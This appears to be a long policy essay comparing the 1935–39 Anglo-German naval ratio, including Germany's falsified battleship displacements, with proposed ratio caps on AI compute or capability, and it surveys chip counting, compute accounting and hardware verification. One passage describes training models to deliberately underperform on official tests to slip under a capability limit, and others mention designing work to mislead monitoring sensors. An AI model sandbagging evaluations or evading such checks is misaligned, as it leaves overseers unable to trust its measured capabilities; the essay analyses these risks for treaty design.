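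One possible source is distillation from a stronger model. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has long complained that rivals do this by sending its models prompts designed to draw out their reasoning and collecting the answers in bulk. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, so their sixfold estimate does not include this shortcut.

If a developer can learn from a rival's model through distillation, its lag depends less on its own share of chips and more on how soon the rival sells access to its best models and how well the rival detects distillation. The reference party could lengthen the lag by keeping its strongest models to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling access to them. Distillation is also better for following than for overtaking, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

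### Uneven growth

The lag varies widely around its average. Epoch's figure for Chinese models ranged from four to 14 months. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on a scale where the best result of each period is 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

Progress at the top has also been uneven. Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A ratio that gave the leader a year's advantage at the earlier pace would have given it a little over six months at the later one. Growth could also slow, which would lengthen the lag. In early 2025, according to Epoch AI, labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic said they could expand reinforcement learning at the rate at the time for only another year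 or two before reaching their hardware limits. But scores were still rising quickly in late 2026.

### Research, training and use

A capped party can shorten its lag by putting more of its compute into research and training. Suppose China has 10 per cent of the American stock and uses half of it for research and training, while American companies use a fifth of theirs. China then has 25 per cent as much compute for this work as the American companies, and at 25-fold growth its lag falls from 8.6 months to about five.

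Little is known about how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI used IPO documents from MiniMax and Z.ai to compare what each company spent on research computing with the cost of its final training runs. The split differed between the two companies, and Epoch considered the evidence inconclusive because it had only three data points.

Pressure to use chips to serve customers is growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be rising much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Reasoning models add to this demand because they generate a lot of text before answering. The country with more customers has to turn some away or leave fewer chips for training, which helps a capped party that serves few customers.

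A cap on a country's share of compute limits how much AI it can run more directly than it limits how good its best model is. If two countries have equally good models and equally efficient software, the one with 35 per cent as many chips can run only 35 per cent as many copies. Distillation might give it a model as good as its rival's, but it would still have fewer copies looking for software flaws or doing research. If the country with more chips mainly fears the amount of work that AI could do for the other side, a cap on the chip stock is a fairly good tool, even when their models are only months apart.

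### A ratio between test scores

A treaty could avoid these uncertainties by limiting capability itself. The obvious candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index used in several of the comparisons above. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, but enough models have been tested on some of the same ones to link the results. A model's ECI score rises if it does well on a benchmark where other models score poorly, even if some of those models were not tested on the same set of benchmarks.

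The method, which Ho and colleagues describe, predicts a model's result on each benchmark with this equation:

result = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply results on that benchmark improve with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a result between 0 and 100 per cent. When C equals D, the model gets 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. The original paper used 1,324 results from 179 models.

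The prediction depends only on the difference between capability C and difficulty D. Adding 100 to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D and halving every α would leave the predictions unchanged too. Epoch writes in its FAQ, "Absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves". It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

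A percentage of such a score is meaningless as well. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The table applies a 35 per cent limit to that score, first on the published scale and then on an equally valid scale with 100 subtracted from every score:

| Scale | Record | 35 per cent of it | Same level on the published scale | Model near that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
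| Published | 174 | 60.9 | 60.9 | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a tiny model from 2023 |
| 100 points lower | 74 | 25.9 | 125.9 | The original GPT-4 |

The same rule would allow either a model useless for most purposes or one that led the world in 2023, depending on a choice made for convenience.

A gap in points avoids this problem, because moving the zero does not change it. A gap in months depends on neither the zero nor the size of a point. In Epoch's September data, the best scores had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 10-point gap is roughly eight and a half months. At the 6 points a year Epoch measured for earlier, non-reasoning models, the same gap would be 20 months.

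The trend gives only an average, and Fable 5.2 scored about six points above it. A rival 10 points behind Fable 5.2's record would have scored 164, which no model had reached in Epoch's data from 1 September. The highest score in that data was 162.5, by Claude Fable 5, released in June. Even if later revisions raised that score above 164, the rival would have been only five months behind on the day of the record.

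The index also shows what a share of compute is worth. Ho and colleagues model capability as rising with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The term b is the quality of the algorithms. If both parties have the same b, the gap between them is k × ln(1 ÷ r), which depends on the compute ratio r but not on how fast compute grows. With their average value for k, and Epoch's two fixed scores to convert the units, a party with 10 per cent of the other's compute would be about 9 points behind, and a party with 35 per cent about 4 points behind. So a share of compute fixes a gap in capability if the algorithms are equal and both parties devote the same share of their compute to training.

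### A measure with a real zero

Percentages are meaningful for some measures of capability. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. This scale has a true zero, so 35 per cent of a ten-hour horizon is three and a half hours.

Ho and colleagues found that scores on their scale predict time horizons fairly well. Combining that relationship with their estimate of k gives a rough conversion:

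share of time horizon ≈ (share of compute)^0.62

With 35 per cent of its rival's compute, a party's best model would handle tasks about half as long as the rival's, and with 10 per cent, about a quarter as long. Holding a party to 35 per cent of its rival's time horizon would require a compute cap of around 18 per cent. These figures are sensitive to k, which varied a good deal between the Llama generations, and a time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes.

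A single overall score also hides specialisation. In the paper, Anthropic's models did better on coding than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. According to the FAQ, a highly specialised model may score low overall despite being very capable in its field. A capped party could therefore stay below a general limit and still build an excellent model for cyberattacks, much as a navy could put a small tonnage into submarines. Separate limits for each field would help, but each would need enough good tests.

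The margin of error is large compared with the gaps a treaty might set. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the recent rate. Scores also change when Epoch adds results or changes its method, as it did on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 points in the September data, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives it 152. A treaty would have to fix one version of the index, and developers would then have years to learn its tests.

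### Low scores and unreleased models

Developers normally want high scores, and Epoch runs its own tests partly because companies may publish only their best results. A capability ratio would reverse the incentive. The capped party would want its models to look weaker than they were, and so would the reference party, because its best score would set the other side's allowance.

A developer could easily make a model underperform on purpose, which is not a concern when an inspector weighs a ship. The developer could train the model to fail questions that resemble the official tests, then undo this with further training. A good result shows that a model can do something, but a bad one may only mean that the testers did not draw the ability out.

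Even safety measures adopted in good faith make scores ambiguous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions because Anthropic's safeguards had flagged them. Testers could count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index. Under a treaty, the choice between these methods could decide whether a model was over the limit.

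Independent testers may not have access to the strongest models. They could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because it was unreleased, and Epoch warns that its estimate of the open-weight gap may be too low because leading companies hold back some of their best models. Companies test these models themselves, but their results may not be comparable. Anthropic's own version of the ECI relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and the reference page *Epoch AI* notes that Anthropic's scores cannot be directly compared with the public ones.

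A limit based only on released models would be easy to avoid, since either party could keep its best system for its own use. If unreleased models counted, the reference party would have to let its rival, or an inspector both sides trusted, test its most secret system before anyone could calculate the limit. The capped party also might not discover that it had broken the limit until it had trained a model. Compute is a cruder measure of capability, but a cap on it applies before training begins.

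## How each side could check the other's count

The 1935 notes gave neither government a right to inspect the other's ships or shipyards. Britain had to rely on what Germany told it and on what the British naval attaché in Berlin and British diplomats in the ports could see. The Naval Intelligence Division in London compared their reports. This was nearly enough for counting ships, because only a few yards could build a battleship, the work took years, and the hull eventually had to float in a harbour.

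Germany was supplying figures by November 1935, when its naval attaché in London told the Admiralty about two armoured ships of 26,000 tons and gave their length, beam, draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), guns and expected completion date. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) cites the record from the German archives.

The Anglo-German agreement of July 1937 made the exchange formal. It came into force on 4 November, according to the Press's *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937), a New Zealand newspaper report. Each government had to report its building programme in the first four months of every year, and the details of large ships four months before laying them down. (This is how Admiral Raeder's lawyer summarised the duties in 1946, in Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*.)

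The British government later said the exchange of reports was meant to "destroy unfounded suspicions of excessive building". It could ease such suspicions, but it could not expose a false report to a government that suspected too little, because neither side could test what the other reported. When Germany ended the exchange in 1939, its government wrote that the exchange depended on "open confidence".

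In an article preserved by Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the *Daily Telegraph* naval correspondent Hector Bywater predicted that the 1937 treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union would "largely eliminate the sinister element of secrecy" in naval building. The German navy, however, kept a record of how inaccurate its reports were.

### The false figures

The navy's memorandum is dated 18 February 1938, and a translation is in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*. It puts each ship's actual displacement beside the figure Germany had given Britain. Hoerber lists slightly different weights:

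| Ship | Declared (tons) | Navy memorandum | Hoerber |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 31,800 |
| *Gneisenau* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 31,800 |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 41,700 |
| *Tirpitz* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 42,900 |

The two figures for the *Scharnhorst* are probably the same weight in different units, since 31,300 of the treaty's tons equal 31,800 metric tons. By the memorandum's figures, all four ships were about 20 per cent heavier than Germany had declared. The Nuremberg prosecutors read out the same percentage in November 1945, according to the transcript on PHDN.

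Germany had told the truth about the *Scharnhorst*'s length and beam. The memorandum gives 226 metres by 30, just as the attaché had. The false dimension was the draught, which Germany declared as 7.5 metres when it was really 8.55. A ship's displacement depends on all three:

displacement = length × beam × draught × fullness × density of seawater

Fullness is the percentage of a rectangular box with those dimensions that the underwater hull fills. The *Scharnhorst* filled 51 per cent of its box on the declared figures and 54 per cent on the real ones. An expert who checked the declared numbers against each other would have found little wrong with them.

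Measuring the draught of the floating ship would not have settled the matter either. Each extra centimetre of draught meant about 50 tons, but the *Scharnhorst* could carry 5,000 to 6,000 tons of fuel, about as much as Germany had concealed, so an observer would have had to know how full the tanks were. The Admiralty had met this difficulty before. According to Hansard (1929), a member of Parliament asked what the new German ships of 10,000 tons would weigh by the older method of measurement, and the government could not say because Germany had not published how much fuel they would carry.

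Britain could count German hulls and tell a small battleship from a large one. At Nuremberg, Raeder agreed that any expert who sighted the *Scharnhorst* would know it was not a 10,000-ton ship. But Britain could not tell a 26,000-ton ship from a 31,000-ton one.

Raeder admitted that the figures broke the 1937 agreement. He said the ships had grown during design, as inexperienced designers added bulkheads to make them harder to sink, and that Germany had reported the original figures. This may be true of the first four ships, but it does not explain the figures for the next class. For a planned battleship called "H", the memorandum gives an actual displacement of 56,200 tons and three alternative figures to declare, 46,850, 45,000 and 43,000, each with a matching false draught. The navy therefore knew the real weight when it was considering which false figure to declare. One office advised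 against declaring more than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

### What the British believed

British experts found a reason to accept the *Bismarck*'s declared dimensions. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history page, the Director of Naval Construction thought the broad beam and shallow draught meant Germany intended to use the ship in the Baltic against the Soviet Union. This is presumably one of the myths in the title of Wark's *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys* (1983), a study of British naval intelligence. Raeder gave an innocent explanation for the shape, testifying that his designers had made ships broad because German river mouths were too shallow for deep ones.

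By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division thought that Germany was probably lying. Maiolo's *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996) examines their suspicion and the Admiralty's technical intelligence between 1936 and 1939. Weapons and Warfare argues that such views were unwelcome because the government did not want a quarrel with Hitler and because believing the Germans was cheaper. That page is a weak source, since it gets the definition of standard displacement wrong. A simpler explanation is that the doubters had no measurement to prove their case.

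Britain's best chance to check Germany's count came when the *Bismarck* was launched in February 1939. Thomas Troubridge, the former attaché in Berlin, recalled after the war that a British diplomat in Hamburg had judged the ship to be "drawing a good deal more than she should". Germany left the agreement ten weeks after the launch.

Even a close look in battle gave only a rough estimate of a ship's size. A British officer who watched the *Bismarck* sink told the Daily Express (1941) that it might be nearer 50,000 tons than 35,000. His figure was very close to the ship's weight with full fuel, 50,900 tons, but about 8,000 tons above its standard displacement, the measure used in the treaty.

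### What the lie did to the ratio

A false weight for each ship becomes a false percentage for the fleet. Germany's share of capital ships was 183,750 tons, or 35 per cent of the old British limit of 525,000. It had three small armoured ships, which it declared at 10,000 tons each, and the four larger ones:

| Basis of the count | Tons | Share of 525,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared weights | 152,000 | 29.0 per cent |
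| Weights given by Raeder's defence | 180,000 | 34.3 per cent |
| Hoerber's weights | 184,100 | 35.1 per cent |
| Hoerber's weights, with two old battleships from 1908 | 210,482 | 40.1 per cent |

Raeder insisted that Germany had not exceeded its total tonnage before the war. His lawyers' figures would have put its capital ships just within the limit. Hoerber's figures would have put them 350 tons over, or far over if the two old ships counted. But the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* were still unfinished in April 1939, and the baseline by then was Britain's actual tonnage, so none of these percentages ever applied to ships in service.

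The false figures could have mattered more later, because on paper Germany still had 31,750 tons to spare, enough for another ship declared at 26,000. The press was already repeating the official weights. Papers Past's *German Navy*, a report from November 1937, lists the two battleships of 35,000 tons and two of 26,000 as part of a programme that "conforms with the 100-35 ratio".

### AI compute from outside

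Unlike warships, chips are much harder to count than to measure. Every chip of a given model performs nearly the same, and anyone who gets hold of one can test it, so the equivalent of a ship's tonnage is fairly easy to establish. But there are millions of chips, they fit in ordinary lorries, and a building full of them looks the same from outside as a half-empty one.

Satellite pictures of a large data centre show the buildings, the electrical substations and the cooling equipment on the roofs, which has to remove about as much heat as the chips and other machines produce. To estimate the site's computing capacity, an analyst can estimate its power from the cooling, divide by the power each chip needs, and multiply by the chip's performance. If the power estimate is 300 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of everything else in the building, the site can run 200,000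 chips. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, it can run 150,000. The analyst also has to guess which chips are inside and whether they have arrived yet.

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

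Seven per cent is a ratio between two sites. For a national ratio, analysts would also have to count all the smaller data centres, which are harder to spot, so they start from the supply of chips instead. Nvidia's published revenue limits how many chips it can have sold. Chinese production is much less certain. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 run from 200,000 to about 800,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that the figure would be at most 200,000.

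Smuggling makes the count more uncertain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smugglers hide their shipments, so the true number may never be known.

### How far the error moves a 10 per cent limit

The size of these errors matters most near a limit such as the 10 per cent in Moolenaar's 2025 letter. Take the starting point used earlier, with 9 million H200-equivalents in the United States and 900,000 in China. Suppose the Chinese figure assumes that Huawei made 500,000 chips in 2025 and that smugglers brought in 140,000 in 2024. By Phillips-Robins and Tan's comparison, a Huawei 910C has about three quarters of an H200's processing power, so Huawei's output could be anything from 152,000 to 606,000 H200-equivalents. If "several hundred thousand" smuggled chips means 300,000, and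 each counts as one H200, the ratio could be any of these:

| Assumption | China's stock | Share of US stock |
|---|---|---|
| Low output, low smuggling | 543,000 | 6.0 per cent |
| Low output, middle smuggling | 673,000 | 7.5 per cent |
| Middle estimates | 900,000 | 10.0 per cent |
| High output, middle smuggling | 1,127,000 | 12.5 per cent |
| High output, high smuggling | 1,287,000 | 14.3 per cent |

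One year of one company's production moves the ratio by five percentage points. The range would be narrower if many of the Huawei chips were weaker than the 910C. Outside observers would see the same evidence whether China was far below the limit or more than 40 per cent above it.

Suppose inspectors could estimate the ratio to within a quarter either way. The true ratio could be as high as 10 per cent if they measured 8 per cent, and as low as 10 per cent if they measured 13.3 per cent, so they could not tell whether China was complying if their estimate fell between 8 and 13.3 per cent. That range of uncertainty would be 480,000 H200-equivalents wide, more than half of China's allowance.

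An error in the American count matters just as much, because the ratio has two numbers in it:

measured ratio = true ratio × (1 + error in China's count) ÷ (1 + error in the US count)

If China's count is 20 per cent too low and the American count is correct, a true ratio of 12.5 per cent looks like 10 per cent. If both counts are 20 per cent too low, the errors cancel. As with test scores, both countries would have a motive to report too little, so China would need to check the American count as well. If an agreement only let Americans inspect Chinese data centres, China's limit would depend on the Americans reporting honestly.

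Counting errors may do more harm to the politics of enforcing the ratio than to its purpose. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year and both sides' algorithms are equally good, a rival with 10 per cent of the leader's compute is 8.6 months behind, and one with 14.3 per cent is 7.3 months behind. An undetected breach of that size would shorten the lead by about six weeks, or by about four months if effective compute grew threefold a year. A government might accept that risk and still find it impossible to defend a treaty whose inspectors could not tell 10 per cent from 14.

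Old errors also matter less as stocks grow. If the American stock tripled to 27 million, the same doubt about Huawei's 2025 output would amount to less than two percentage points. But by then there would be new production to estimate, unless the agreement had started with good records of new chips.

### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would be the most direct way to keep such records. It would list every AI chip with its model, serial number, owner and location, and the owner would report any sale, move or scrapping. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so several small buildings could replace a large one. Chips also come from only a few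 factories.

Each country would first declare its chips for the registry, and inspectors would visit the data centres to count them. The inspectors would then monitor the factories, so that each new chip was registered when it was made, and use cameras to check that declared chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately, because they need access more than new technology. These steps would cover most of what the two countries had to check for a cap on the stock of chips.

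It would miss any undeclared chip that left the factory, or that smugglers brought in, before monitoring began. On the figures above, there could be several hundred thousand such chips at the start. The gap would matter less as those chips aged, provided inspectors could see all new production. That would require China to open Huawei's suppliers to foreign inspectors, and Taiwan, as the home of TSMC, to take part.

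### Checks on what the chips are doing

A limit on training runs, or on any other use, also requires checks on what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, divide these checks into those that confirm the declared work is what the developer says it is and those that confirm no other work is going on, whether in the same data centre or somewhere hidden.

The main proposal for checking declared work is compute accounting. A data centre records everything its chips do. Inspectors choose parts of the record and rerun that work on computers both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Then they add up the chip-hours. If the confirmed work accounts for nearly all of the time the chips were available, too little time was left for a forbidden training run.

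"Nearly all" has to mean a very high percentage. The run of 10,000 chips for 100 days worked out earlier comes to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors confirmed 90 per cent of that data centre's time, the remaining tenth would be enough for 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. They would have to account for about 97 per cent to rule out a breach. The percentage would be higher for a larger data centre or a longer period.

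Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of equipment that could help without changes inside the AI chip. A network tap would copy the data that chips send to each other, so that a secure computer could compare it with the declared work. Sensors would record things like power use, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the machines did. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. But the software that would interpret the readings is unfinished, and a developer might design its work to produce misleading readings.

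Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that power use can distinguish one kind of work from another when the developer is a government trying to hide something. They prefer to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside it and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to customers, but it would keep the group from contributing efficiently to a large training run. This would also make chips a little more like ships, because a chip installed for one purpose could not easily switch to the other. Inspectors would have to visit regularly to check that nobody had added faster connections, but they would not need to read any code.

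Several groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together even if they are far apart, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch data centres that would otherwise be too small to matter.

### Hardware features

Chips could do some of the checking. Under one proposal, a chip would prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

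In more ambitious designs, a chip would start only with approved system software, keep signed records of the programs it ran, or refuse to do prohibited work. Baker and colleagues think features like these could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they monitor the computing directly. Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have made or announced chips with Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot test with Anthropic.

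Existing versions probably could not withstand an attack by a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module that Intel had designed and had certified to a high standard. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Software updates usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, so fixing one might mean replacing millions of AI chips. The United States would also have little reason to trust a security feature that Huawei had built, and China would have the same doubt about Nvidia's.

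A separate secure processor beside the AI chip might avoid some of this. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed suitable network taps among the equipment that would still have to be developed or found.

### People

If there had been naval inspectors, they might have learned more from a designer willing to talk than from measuring the ships. Germany's navy staff and people in the shipyards knew the true weights. Baker and colleagues would draw on this kind of inside knowledge to check AI developers, through protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. None of these methods needs new technology, and all of them can be used to look for hidden chips as well as false records.

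The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Anyone in Germany who accurately reported a violation in 1938 would have risked his life, and the memorandum became public only after the Allies had won the war. Baker and colleagues regard protecting whistleblowers from a hostile state as one of the problems a whistleblower programme would have to solve.

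Here is how the two reviews rate the main methods:

| Method | State of development | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Could start now, with access | Chips nobody declared |
| Re-running work and accounting for chip-hours | Needs research and computers both sides trust | Unconfirmed time and misleading records |
| Network taps and sensors | Need development and testing | Deliberately misleading signals |
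| Features inside chips | Weak versions exist | Tampering, untrusted makers, old chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Ready | Few or loyal participants |

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that several methods used together could catch what any one of them missed, if governments fund the research. Most of that research concerns what chips are doing, but a ratio cap on chip stocks depends mainly on an accurate count of the chips. For that count, the inspections and informants available now may matter more than the most advanced hardware.

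### Openness and secrecy

Governments may refuse checks that would work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but that the same openness can reveal things an enemy could use. A government will prefer to keep arming if proving compliance would require it to reveal more than it safely can. One of their cases is great-power competition between the world wars.

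Raeder said that the *Scharnhorst*'s extra weight had gone into making the ship harder to sink. Inspectors who walked through the hull to find out why it was so heavy would have learned how Germany had divided it into compartments, which would have helped an enemy torpedo it. Both sides could have agreed instead to measure only the draught, on a set day with the tanks empty. That would have shown Britain the ship's weight but not where the weight was, and a difference of more than a metre would have been plain.

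AI inspections also vary in how much they reveal. Counting chips shows where a country keeps them, which could help an enemy choose targets for sabotage or attack, though the largest sites are already visible from space. Re-running a developer's work exposes its code, its data and perhaps the trained model, which a rival could copy and use at once. A country might reasonably let inspectors count its chips but not re-run its developers' work.

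A secure computer could reduce the exposure by examining the records and reporting only "pass" or "fail" to inspectors, which leaves very little room to smuggle out a secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip proving its location could likewise reveal only a general area. Both sides would have to trust the computer, though, and inspectors could not tell from a "fail" alone whether they had found a serious breach or a broken sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first and moving to more intrusive checks only if the answer is unsatisfactory, so the developer would have to reveal more when it had most to hide.

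A ratio between chip stocks would also require more openness from China than from the United States. American chip sales are partly public, so China would learn less from a full count of American chips than the United States would learn from a count of Chinese ones. A ratio between training runs would require more openness from the United States, which has the stronger models and so would risk more from checks on training.

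## What the limit held back and how Germany left it

When Germany left the agreement in April 1939, its navy was about a fifth the size of the Commonwealth's. It could have grown by three quarters without reaching the limit.

The capital ships are the best documented part of the fleet. Hoerber's list comes to 125,882 tons without the unfinished *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*. The other classes take more guesswork:

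| Class | In service, April 1939 (tons) | 35 per cent of the treaty totals |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 125,900 | 183,750 |
| Aircraft carriers | 0 | 47,250 |
| Cruisers | 36,000 | 118,650 |
| Destroyers | 52,500 (assumed) | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 25,000 | 18,445 |
| Total | about 240,000 | 420,595 |

The cruiser figure is for six light cruisers at 6,000 tons each, the Versailles limit, and the destroyer figure assumes that Germany had filled its quota. The submarine figure comes from a newspaper report of January 1939, Papers Past's *German Claims*, which put British submarines at about 70,000 tons and estimated that Germany would need 45,000 tons to catch up. The total could be off by about 10 per cent, but Germany would still be far below its allowance.

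Shortages held Germany back more than the ratio did. The army and the air force had priority over the navy for steel, and the navy also lacked building slips, skilled workers and foreign currency. Lord Stanhope, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the Cabinet on 3 May 1939 that Germany was building ships as fast as it could and would still not pass 35 per cent before 1942 or 1943.

German planners expected to take longer to reach the limit. A transcript in the Nuremberg Trials Project (1946) includes an affidavit by Vice Admiral Lohmann, a witness for Admiral Raeder's defence. According to Lohmann, the navy's long-term goal after 1935 was a fleet with 35 per cent of the tonnage Britain actually had. He said the navy planned to reach that goal in 1944–45 because large ships needed so much money, material, yard space and time. Lohmann had a motive to describe a navy that respected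 its limit, but he would not have needed to invent the delays to do so.

The fleet's growth gives a date closer to Stanhope's. If Germany's share rose from 9 per cent in June 1935 to 20 per cent in April 1939, it grew by about 23 per cent a year and would have reached 35 per cent in early 1942 at that pace. On any of these estimates, the agreement ended roughly three to six years before the limit on total tonnage would have kept Germany from building a ship.

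### The fleet Britain wanted Germany to build

A limit can affect a fleet's composition before it affects its size. Maiolo argues in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39* that the 35 per cent limit did this by steering Germany towards a smaller, balanced copy of the Royal Navy, the kind of fleet the Admiralty thought would be easiest to beat.

Commander Hellmuth Heye, the German navy's senior operations officer, came to the same conclusion. The navy began to plan for a war against Britain in May 1938, and Heye studied how to fight it. He saw no realistic chance that a balanced German fleet could defeat the Royal Navy, and he recommended submarines, light cruisers and small armoured ships that would attack merchant shipping together. He also criticised the building priorities that followed from the agreement. The historian Geoffrey Till and the German navy's official history also hold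 that a raiding fleet was Germany's best chance of hurting Britain.

It is less clear that the agreement prevented Germany from building one. Other senior officers took up Heye's idea, but Hitler overruled them. He wanted a balanced fleet, both for its prestige and to win control of the sea in a great North Sea battle.

Hitler insisted on battleships again when he was about to discard the limits. Raeder's first draft of a new building programme relied on armoured ships, long-range cruisers and submarines. Hitler rejected it, and on 27 January 1939 he approved Plan Z, which would give Germany ten battleships and four aircraft carriers by 1948. Germany left the agreement in April and was then free to build any fleet it liked, but it still put battleships first. In July, Raeder cancelled the plan's twelve new armoured ships, which were meant for raiding.

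Raeder's testimony, on the Battleship Bismarck Website, also weakens the case that the agreement influenced German shipbuilding. The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* began as two more small armoured ships, a type the Admiralty particularly wanted Germany to stop building. Raeder said the navy redesigned them as battleships to match the new French *Dunkerque* class. France would have built the *Dunkerque* with or without an Anglo-German agreement.

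The best evidence for Maiolo's view is Raeder's earlier plan. In 1933 he proposed a fleet for 1948 with eight armoured ships, three carriers, 18 cruisers, 48 destroyers and 74 submarines, but no battleships, and two years later he was building battleships. But Hitler had abandoned the Versailles limits in the meantime, and a navy that could suddenly build large ships might well have done so under any agreement. Hitler's own taste favoured the same kind of fleet as the category limits did, so the British would probably have got the fleet they preferred without those limits.

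### The one limit that Germany reached

Sixteen months after signing, Germany had committed its whole submarine allowance, though it was still years from filling its allowance for battleships. Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946) quotes a German record of a decision on 27 October 1936 to use the submarine tonnage still available under the agreement and to order eleven boats, U-41 to U-51, at once. Raeder confirmed that these boats were the rest of Germany's entitlement.

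Going from 45 per cent to parity in submarines would have given Germany another 28,985 tons by the treaty totals, enough for 57 boats of 500 tons. Germany could have claimed this tonnage in 1936, since the submarine clause required only notice and a discussion, but it waited until December 1938. In 1936 Hitler still hoped for an understanding with Britain, and asking for parity would have been provocative because the British remembered the submarine campaign of 1917. The restraint was real, but it lasted only as long as Hitler wanted good relations with Britain.

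The delay mattered because Germany went to war short of submarines. When Raeder was asked how many it would have needed for an aggressive war, he said a multiple of what it had in October 1939. He was defending himself against a charge of planning such a war, but Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had only a few dozen and thought he needed 300.

Both the agreement and Germany's spending on battleships contributed to the shortage of submarines. Germany's four new battleships cost nearly 800 million marks, which would have paid for more than a hundred extra submarines. Claiming parity earlier would have helped only if Hitler had also been willing to spend less on battleships.

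### From the battleship orders to the Reichstag speech

In November 1937 Hitler told Lord Halifax, soon to be foreign secretary, that the naval agreement was the only part of Anglo-German relations that nobody had wrecked. The next month he ordered the navy to start on six more battleships with 16-inch guns.

These six ships could not fit within the ratio. Even at 35,000 tons each, the limit then in force for a single battleship, they would have added 210,000 tons, more than Germany's entire share of capital ships. Together with the seven ships that Germany declared at 152,000 tons, they would have made a battle fleet of 362,000 tons. That would have been within 35 per cent only if Britain had more than a million tons of capital ships, about twice the old treaty total. More than a year before he renounced the agreement, Hitler had therefore chosen a fleet that would break it, although the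 ships would take so long to build that he did not yet have to decide when to renounce it.

During 1938 German leaders used the agreement mainly as leverage, by threatening to withdraw from it. On 16 April Göring told the British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, that he bitterly regretted Hitler had consented to it without getting anything in exchange. London later told Henderson that a general understanding with Germany would hardly be possible if Germany denounced the agreement.

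In September, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, Hitler told Chamberlain that if Britain meant to intervene in a European war, the political conditions for the naval agreement no longer existed and Germany ought to denounce it. Chamberlain tried to secure the agreement through the declaration that he and Hitler signed in Munich on 30 September, which described it as a symbol of the two peoples' wish never to go to war with each other again. Within weeks, London was receiving reports that Germany was considering denouncing the agreement anyway.

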